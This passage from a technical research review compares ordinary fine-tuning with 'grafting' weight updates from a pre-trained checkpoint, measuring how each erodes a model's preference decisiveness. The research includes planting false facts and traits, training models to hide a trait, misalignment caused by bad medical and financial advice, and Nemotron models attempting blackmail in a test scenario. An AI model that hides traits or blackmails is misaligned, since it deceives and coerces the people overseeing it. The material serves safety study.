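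3. The Thurstonian fit converts this accident into a utility. Near an even split, with $\sigma=1$, a gap of $g$ between two utilities changes the predicted probability by about $g/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or $0.282g$. An item's partners have an average utility of about zero, so the fitted utilities spread out with standard deviation

$$s \approx \frac{b}{0.282\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.15 for the 80% bias and 0.25 for the complete bias.

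4. Putting these into the bell-curve formula, $D_\mu = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(s)$, gives scores of about 0.10 and 0.16.

So a model that pays no attention to the items could score between 10 and 16 on the 0-to-100 scale, depending on the strength of its position bias. The same calculation gives the floor for other ways of running the panel, always with about 50 comparisons per item:

| How researchers read the answers | Score with no preferences |
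|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one random order, 80% position bias | 0.10 |
| Token probabilities, one random order, complete position bias | 0.16 |
| One sampled answer per comparison, no position bias | 0.16 |
| Ten sampled answers per comparison, no position bias | 0.05 |
| Token probabilities, both orders, the same bias for every pair | 0 |

The estimate assumes that partners are chosen at random, and adaptive selection could raise it. After the first round, when each item has had only about 10 comparisons, the formula gives 0.21 for the 80% bias and 0.33 for the complete bias. If later rounds mainly pair items with similar scores, items that scored high by chance in the first round are compared with others that did too, and their early advantage takes longer to disappear. A penalty on large utilities would lower the floor. The most reliable way to find the floor is to run the published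 panel code with the language model replaced by a short program that always gives the first option a probability of 0.8.

This floor matters most for the full-weight experiment on Qwen3-14B by Nutter and colleagues, where decisiveness fell from 18 to 11 with ordinary training. That 11, the grafted model's 14, and the 16 of a model trained on the documents before its assistant training are all within the estimated range for a model with no preferences. The starting model's 18 is not far above it. These models may still have had preferences, because a model with little position bias would have a floor near zero, and a score of 11 would then reflect real preferences.

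The floor also distorts retention. Random error and the real spread of utilities combine by adding their squares, as independent errors usually do. If both models had an 80% position bias, removing its effect would lower the 18 to about 15.5 and the 11 to about 5.6. The ordinary narrow training would then have preserved 36% of the model's decisiveness, rather than the 61% calculated from the printed scores. With scores this low, neither percentage is very reliable. Similar caution applies to the reasoning version of OLMo, which dropped to between 18.0 and 21.6 with adapters trained after its assistant training had begun.

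This error matters less for the main results. Subtracting it from Qwen's 33.4 leaves about 32.4. Decisiveness halved in Qwen and Llama, a drop far too large to come from this floor, though a strong position bias could still have weakened the preferences that the panel measured.

### Does decisiveness rise with capability?

A measured loss of decisiveness matters only if decisiveness is connected to something else. The best-supported connection is with general capability. Mazeika and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment both found that stronger models tend to have firmer preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found the same when models had to act on their choices. Across their 20 models, preference strength correlated with a broad index of capability at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks, so capability accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in strength.

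Their evidence on the consistency of preferences is weaker. More capable models had fewer circular preferences on the questions, with a correlation of −0.67. When the researchers left out models with strong position biases, this weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation fell to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with 13 models. They didn't run this check on preference strength, which is closer to decisiveness and which they calculate with position bias already removed.

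Wang, Lobanova and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or unstable preferences. That is fair for describing a model's overall behaviour, but it doesn't help much in diagnosing a fine-tuned model, because position bias and weakened preferences are different faults and may need different repairs.

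The trend across models also has large exceptions. Llama-3.3-70B has the highest starting score of any model that Nutter and colleagues tested, but it ranks second from the bottom on the capability index that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues used. A difference in decisiveness between two unrelated models is therefore not a reliable sign of a difference in quality. Comparing one model before and after training avoids this problem, but the correlation across models can't establish whether a model that loses half its decisiveness also becomes less capable. The modest benchmark losses in the fine-tuned models suggest that decisiveness can fall without a comparable loss of capability.

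### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

The link with behaviour is weaker still. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested it with seven models and four kinds of writing: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote entries for a competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three language models judged the paired entries without seeing the outcomes.

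If the models put more effort into outcomes that matched their stated preferences, the entries written for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The preference rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so noisy preferences can't explain the result.

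The tasks were also sensitive enough to detect a change in effort. Adding an appeal to the importance of doing well raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Sufficiently bad outcomes could also affect performance. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause attached. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used causes that the models had probably learned to avoid in training, so its results are consistent with strong, shared aversions influencing behaviour while ordinary preferences don't.

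The paper also cites more favourable evidence from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences agreed with their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This difference is plausible because advising someone where to donate involves choosing between options, as answering a question on the panel does, while translating a paragraph well doesn't require the model to compare things it might care about.

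Preferences may also affect what a model chooses to work on. In experiments by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, models had to start the task they picked, and most showed clear patterns in their choices. For instance, they were more likely to take the shorter of two jobs when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative. An agent that chooses its own next step might therefore behave differently after its preferences flatten, even if it does each step as well as before. To test this, researchers could give the starting model and the fine-tuned model the same open-ended tasks many times and measure how consistently each resolves the same trade-off.

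A model can become less decisive and better behaved at the same time. Nutter and colleagues altered a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model with an update learned from documents about good values. Its decisiveness was 54, against 62 for the comparison model, but it attempted blackmail in only 1.2% of runs of a test scenario, against 37%. It also scored higher on average in the other alignment tests. Because the documents were meant to improve its behaviour, this result doesn't show that losing decisiveness is harmless.

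### Indifference and conflict

A forced choice can't distinguish a model with no leaning either way from one with strong reasons on both sides, because both can split 50/50. If the tax model splits evenly between funding a library and restoring a park, it may have no view about either, or it may value both highly and have no settled way to rank them.

This difference doesn't show up in the usual Thurstonian model, which gives every item the same variance. If each item has its own variance, conflict could appear as two items with equal average utility and large variances. A standard way to tell the cases apart is to make one option slightly better and ask again. Philosophers discuss this as the small-improvement argument.

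Suppose the library and the park have the same average utility, and adding a small cash gift raises the library's by 0.5. The probability of choosing the library rises from 50% to 87% if both items have a variance of 0.1, but only to 57% if both have a variance of 4. The gift usually decides the choice for a model that is close to indifferent, but it has little effect on a conflicted model because many other considerations favor each option.

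The researcher also has to check that the model values the money at all, by offering the library with the money against the same library without it. If the model splits evenly there too, it hasn't shown any conflict, because it may have lost its preference for money along with the rest. Comparing both items with something trivial, such as a pencil, is a similar check. A model that splits evenly between a library and a park should still choose either over the pencil.

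A model may also be right to be undecided. It will never drive the sports car or borrow a book, so an even split between them is sensible. A developer might deliberately train for neutrality on contested political questions and would expect the score to fall. High decisiveness can also be a fault. Some models firmly value the lives of people from one country above those from another. This raises their score on the panel, so a training method that removed the bias would lower it.

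It therefore helps to report separate scores for different groups of pairs. A weaker preference is hard to defend when almost any reasonable person would have a clear one, such as for a new park over a devastating earthquake. It may be harmless, or even an improvement, when reasonable people differ or have no reason to care. Researchers should sort the pairs into these groups in advance, as with items related to the training subject.

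These ambiguities are another reason not to treat the score as a target, which Arcadia Alignment warns against. Anyone could raise decisiveness by training the model on a few thousand forced choices with arbitrary but firm answers. The model would then choose confidently between a kayak and a card game, but might be just as erratic as before when a real task involved a trade-off. Developers who use the panel to compare training methods should keep its items, and any close variants, out of the training data.

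## Training an earlier checkpoint and transferring the update

Nutter and colleagues proposed grafting as a way to plant beliefs and traits with less damage. Grafting trains the pre-trained checkpoint instead of the finished assistant. In most of their comparisons, grafted models kept more of their decisiveness than models trained in the usual way, but in some cases the planted trait was also much weaker.

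### Adding a weight change to another checkpoint

Grafting requires the weights of the pre-trained checkpoint, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and those of the starting model, $\theta_{\text{start}}$. The two models have the same architecture, so a change to one model's weights can be added to the other's.

1. Train the pre-trained checkpoint on the narrow data, and call the change in its weights $\Delta$. With LoRA, $\Delta$ is the adapter.
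2. Choose a strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, the change keeps the size it had in training.
3. Add the change to the starting model, without training it any further:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\Delta$$

Nutter and colleagues call the usual procedure native training. It uses the same documents and objective but fits $\Delta$ to the weights of the starting model. They used a strength of 1 in nearly all their experiments.

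Some simple algebra shows why this might work. Let $A = \theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the change that assistant training made. At full strength,

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta + A.$$

This resembles the pre-trained checkpoint after narrow training and then assistant training. A developer could also do the training in that order by adding the documents during mid-training, a late phase of pre-training. But they would then have to repeat the assistant training after every change to the documents, which is slow and expensive. Grafting reuses the existing assistant training.

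The resemblance is only approximate, because assistant training would probably have changed the weights differently if it had started from a model already trained on the documents. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the pre-trained checkpoint and 1.6 in the assistant, so $A$ is 0.6. Training on the documents moves it from 1.0 to 1.2, so $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the grafted weight is 1.8. In the real sequence, assistant training would start from 1.2. It might add 0.6 again and reach 1.8. But if a value near 1.6 fits the assistant examples best, it might add only about 0.4 and erase the effect of the documents. Grafting can't reproduce this erasure, because $A$ comes from assistant training that started without $\Delta$.

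The weight change $\Delta$ can also have a different effect in the assistant than in the pre-trained model, because training fits $\Delta$ to the pre-trained weights, many of which have changed in the assistant.

### Earlier uses of the same arithmetic

Researchers had already used this sum to teach chat models new languages. *Chat Vector* (2023) trains a pre-trained model on text in the new language, then adds $A$, which it calls the chat vector. This gives the same weights as adding the language update to the chat model. *GIFT* (2026) describes a more similar method, Shadow-FT, which trains the pre-trained model on a task and transfers the update to the assistant, because tuning the assistant directly is unstable. *GIFT* itself also trains the pre-trained model, but uses the assistant's confidence in each token to weight the loss, so that the update suits the assistant better.

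Adding the chat vector doesn't always work well. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model made this way scored 3.18% higher than the assistant that supplied the vector, but a 30-billion-parameter one scored 2.55% lower, mostly because it did worse on English knowledge questions. These benchmark scores don't show whether the models kept their preferences.

### Decisiveness after grafting

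Nutter and colleagues measured decisiveness in several experiments with grafted models. In the OLMo rows, the native column gives the range for adapters trained after different stages of assistant training.

| Model and narrow training | Starting model | Native | Grafted | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, four planted traits | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four planted traits | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 | 73% |
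| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, animal welfare | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 | 85% |
| OLMo-3-32B Instruct, animal welfare | 61.3 | 31.9–44.2 | 63.4 | No measurable loss |
| OLMo-3-32B Think, animal welfare | 33.2 | 18.0–21.6 | 35.3 | No measurable loss |
| Qwen3-14B, full-weight training | 17.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 51% |
| Nemotron 120B, documents about good values | 62 | – | 54 | Unknown |

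All of these figures come from the team that proposed the method, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

In the two experiments with four traits, grafting preserved general preferences better than native training for every trait in both models. Its advantage looks much larger on Llama than on Qwen, partly because of the measurement scale. If the items' utilities follow a bell curve, the grafted Qwen models kept about 51% of the original spread of utilities, compared with 35% after native training. The grafted Llama models kept about 55%, compared with 19%. By this rough measure, both models lost nearly half the spread with grafting, and Llama benefited more because native training had reduced its spread more.

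How well grafting works depends on more than the model. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 35% with planted traits and 85% with false facts. The two experiments used different documents and training recipes. The false-fact data also included ordinary web text and instruction-following examples, but no comparison tests how that mixture alone affects the graft.

### A weaker trait, and a reversal after more training

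Grafting was least successful at producing the trait in Llama. On the 0-to-100 scale for how strongly a model shows its trait, Llama's average rose from 27.2 to 74.6 with native training but only to 42.5 with grafting, about a third of the increase. In Qwen, grafting produced about 80% of the native increase. Both Llama versions showed about the same level of belief that PRISM-4, the fictional model in the documents, was real. This suggests that the grafted version had learned about the fictional world without taking on much of PRISM-4's character.

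In one example, a farmer with 12 sheep on two acres wants to add 20 more. The natively trained Llama model that cares about animals objected to the crowding and declined to recommend the plan without substantial changes. The grafted model explained carrying capacity, grazing pressure and manure, much as an ordinary assistant would. Someone who wants a mild, realistic trait might prefer the grafted model, but it would be a poor choice for a test that needs a strong trait.

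The example comes from models that had also been through the second round of training, which teaches a model to hide its trait. Nutter and colleagues ran this round directly on the grafted models, as they did on the native ones. The table gives averages over the four traits.

| Model and training | Decisiveness, native | Decisiveness, grafted | Trait score, native | Trait score, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
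| Qwen3-14B, documents only | 33.4 | 44.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, then KTO | 37.5 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, then supervised fine-tuning | 45.9 | 47.7 | 75.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, documents only | 41.6 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, then KTO | 48.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, then supervised fine-tuning | 52.6 | 44.8 | 79.8 | 75.5 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the grafted Llama models were less decisive than the native ones. Training on the same conversations raised the native score by 11 points and lowered the grafted score by more than 28. A developer who plans further training therefore can't assume that a graft's benefit will last, and has to run the panel again after that training.

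Earlier, the second round seemed to repair some of the damage from the documents, but here it harmed a model whose preferences were mostly intact. Perhaps the second round pushes Llama's decisiveness towards about 50 wherever it starts. This is only a guess, because the evidence comes from one model family and one kind of conversation.

### Protection, or just a smaller dose?

Grafting sometimes teaches the model less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it might preserve preferences only because it changes the model less. Stopping fine-tuning after a few steps would preserve them for the same reason. The false-facts experiment tests this explanation most directly.

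Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents for one false claim at a time. The five claims were that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, that Twitter went back to its old name 14 days after becoming X, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a Python textbook, that young children dream only in black and white, and that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They dropped a sixth claim, about a dentist, because they couldn't reproduce the belief scores obtained by the researchers who had created the documents. They measured the model's belief in each claim with 50 questions, some open-ended, some multiple choice and some in conversations where the user pushed back.

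The fully trained native models scored higher than the grafted ones on belief in the claims (92.8 against 81.8). So Nutter and colleagues saved checkpoints of the native models at every eighth of the training run and, for each claim, picked the earliest one that matched the grafted model on the open-ended questions. That checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training for two claims and three-eighths of the way through for the other three.

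| Version | Belief in the false claims | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.8 | 65.3 |
| Native, full run | 92.8 | 30.6 |
| Native, stopped early | 84.2 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 60.1 |

Stopping the native models early recovered only 2.5 points of decisiveness. By then, they had already lost 93% of what they would lose in the full run. At roughly equal belief, the graft still scored 27 points higher than the early-stopped models and avoided 84% of the loss. A smaller dose can't explain a difference this large, at least for these facts. The result also suggests that stopping sooner may do little to protect a model.

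The learning rate fell steadily until the end of the run, so it was still at 62% to 75% of its initial value when the early checkpoints were saved. A separate, shorter run that reduced the rate to zero might have done less damage.

The researchers also tried to match belief by reducing the strength of the finished native adapter for four of the five claims. Average decisiveness rose to 38.0, which was higher than with early stopping but 22 points lower than with grafting. Open-ended belief was slightly below the graft's.

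The planted-trait experiments also include some comparisons in which the grafted and native models showed a trait with similar strength. After KTO, the grafted Llama models showed their traits about as strongly as the native ones but were 12 points more decisive. The grafted DeepSeek model showed its trait slightly more strongly than the native one (54.3 against 50.3) and kept more of its decisiveness. The large advantage of grafting on Llama before the second round is harder to interpret because the trait was much weaker in the grafted models, so part of the advantage could reflect a weaker effect on the model.

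### Why the earlier checkpoint might matter

The developers of OLMo-3-32B released checkpoints from many points in its training, so researchers can vary which checkpoint they train an adapter on. Its assistant training has two branches, Instruct and Think, which start from the same pre-trained checkpoint. Each branch goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues used the animal-welfare documents to train one adapter on the shared checkpoint and others after each stage of both branches. They then tested every adapter on every checkpoint of its branch.

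Only the adapter trained before assistant training left decisiveness intact. The others lowered it by 17 to 29 points on the final Instruct model. An adapter trained right after supervised fine-tuning seriously reduced decisiveness when moved to the final model, so moving an update between checkpoints isn't enough to make it harmless.

The documents were the same each time, so their content and format can't explain the difference by themselves. This fits the hypothesis that the damage comes from interference with assistant training. One way it could happen is that the assistant has become a slightly worse predictor of ordinary documents, because it has learned to answer people. Training it on documents would then push some weights back to where they were. In a simplified form, if the new content requires a change $S$ and the training also undoes a fraction $c$ of the assistant training, the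 native model ends up at

$$\theta_{\text{native}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-c)A + S.$$

A graft avoids the loss because the pre-trained checkpoint has no assistant training to undo. Fine-tuning that checkpoint teaches it only $S$, and all of $A$ remains when the two changes are added. One could test this explanation by measuring how much the native weight change points opposite to $A$.

A shift back towards predicting documents can't fully explain the loss of decisiveness. Models trained on conversations, which shouldn't cause that shift, also became less decisive in Arcadia Alignment's tests. The second round of training, which sharply lowered the grafted Llama's score, also used conversations. Perhaps any narrow training that starts from an assistant disturbs its preferences.

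In the OLMo experiment, the graft from the pre-trained checkpoint protected preferences best, but this may be because its effect was weaker overall. That checkpoint is further from the final model than the others are, so its adapter may fit the final weights less well. The graft instilled little of the intended belief, which is some evidence for this explanation. When a judge scored the final Instruct models' replies for belief in PRISM-4 and its maker, the score was 90 out of 100 with native training and 0 with the graft. On the Think branch, the scores were 100 and 10.

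The trait itself carried over better. On the final Think model, the graft scored 51.0 for animal welfare, compared with 55.1 for native training, and its decisiveness was 35.3, compared with at most 21.6. On Instruct, the trait scores were 42.4 for the graft and 57.0 for native training. A generally weak update would be unlikely to produce the Think result, though this model's decisiveness was low before training and its reasoning format makes the panel harder to trust. The false-facts experiment is better evidence that grafting protects preferences, and the OLMo experiment is better evidence that the checkpoint matters, but neither shows what happens inside the model.

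### Comparison with real mid-training

To check whether grafting imitates narrow training followed by assistant training, Nutter and colleagues carried out both steps on Qwen3-14B for comparison. They changed all the model's weights instead of using adapters. They trained the pre-trained checkpoint on an equal mixture of animal-welfare documents and educational web pages, about 27 million tokens in total, and then gave it assistant training on 200,000 examples. For a control model, they replaced the animal-welfare documents with web pages and kept the assistant training the same.

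They used an anchored graft, which adds the difference between the document-trained and web-trained checkpoints to the control model. Subtracting the web-trained checkpoint removes whatever the web pages taught and leaves mostly the effect of the documents. A plain graft subtracts the original pre-trained checkpoint instead, which saves a training run.

| Model | Decisiveness | Trait score | School mathematics |
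|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17.6 | 28.6 | 81.8 |
| Mid-trained | 16.3 | 45.9 | 91.8 |
| Anchored graft | 14.3 | 72.4 | 64.5 |
| Native | 10.8 | 65.8 | 2.5 |
| Plain graft | 9.5 | 76.1 | 56.2 |

The anchored graft came closer to the mid-trained model than native training did, but the plain graft was less decisive than either. All five scores are low enough that a model with no preferences could get something similar, so the ranking is weak evidence about preferences. The control probably scored low because it received only a small fraction of the assistant training that a commercial model does. Grafting had a much clearer benefit in mathematics, where both grafts largely kept the model's ability and native training almost wiped it out.

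Both grafts scored far higher on the trait than the mid-trained model, which suggests that real assistant training weakens the trait, as in the single-weight example. A researcher who used the graft to predict the result of mid-training would have overestimated the trait by about 26 points.

The same thing happened in the blackmail tests on Nemotron. Cho and colleagues, who mid-trained the model on the documents about good values, reported that it never attempted blackmail before assistant training. When Nutter and colleagues tested it after supervised fine-tuning, it attempted blackmail in 31.5% of runs, not far below the control's 37%. The graft, which avoided this weakening, did so in only 1.2%. The graft's lower rate is better for safety, but it is a poor estimate of how much mid-training reduced blackmail in the fine-tuned model.

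The control scored 62 for decisiveness, the mid-trained Nemotron 57 and the graft 54. Native training at this scale was too expensive to try, so it isn't known whether it would have caused a larger loss than the graft. Position bias may explain part of the eight-point drop from the control to the graft. The graft's individual answers were nearly as firm as the control's, with an average strength of about 95 out of 100 compared with about 98, but order consistency fell from 69.8 to 65.2. If order consistency is the share of pairs where the model picks the same item in both orders, as its name suggests, this fall alone would account for roughly half of the drop in decisiveness.

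### Training data made of conversations

Documents suit a pre-trained checkpoint, but an accountancy firm would probably train on questions and answers. To test whether grafting works with questions and answers, Nutter and colleagues trained the pre-trained checkpoint of Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They put the conversations in the assistant's chat format and trained only on the answers.

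With native training, 15.0% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after the medical data and 17.0% after the financial data. With a graft at normal strength, almost none were. Misaligned answers appeared only when the update was multiplied by 2.5 to 3, which gave 15.8% for the medical data and up to 12.2% for the financial data. Even after three passes through the data instead of one, the graft had no visible effect at normal strength.

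The grafts' answers stayed mostly coherent at the higher strength. At their peak, a judge rated 92% of the medical graft's answers and 87% of the financial graft's as coherent. The native medical model fell below 80% at a strength of only 1.25. But coherent here means that an answer makes sense, which doesn't require consistent preferences, and the experiment didn't measure decisiveness at these strengths.

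A firm that grafted its tax training might therefore find that, at $\alpha = 1$, the model had learned almost nothing about tax. It would have to raise the strength in steps and run a tax test and the preference panel at each step. Raising the strength doesn't always fix a weak graft. In the false-facts experiment, higher strengths quickly broke both the grafted and the native models.

### When grafting isn't possible

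Many developers release only the finished assistant, so others have no earlier checkpoint to train. Customers who can fine-tune a model only through the developer's own service don't have one either. Even with both sets of weights, the matrices have to match, so a change of vocabulary or architecture between the two versions would prevent simply adding the update to the assistant's weights.

Some training also depends on behaviour that the pre-trained checkpoint lacks. For example, training a model not to cheat on programming tasks requires a model that already attempts the tasks and sometimes cheats. Nutter and colleagues expect grafting to be of limited use in such cases. They also leave open whether several grafts can be combined in one model.

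*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) covers language adaptation when the earlier checkpoint is unavailable. It trains the chat model directly on text in the new language, then blends the resulting weights with the original chat model's to recover chat and instruction-following abilities. The paper does not examine preferences.

The false-facts experiment gives some idea of what blending would do for decisiveness. Running a native adapter at strength $s$ is the same as taking a weighted average of the two models:

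$$\theta_{\text{start}} + s\Delta_{\text{native}} = (1-s)\,\theta_{\text{start}} + s\,\theta_{\text{native}}$$

This adjustment raised average decisiveness from 30.6 to 38.0, while the graft reached 60.1. On this evidence, blending is a weak substitute for a pre-trained checkpoint, though the language method's results could differ because it blends along a curve instead of a straight line.
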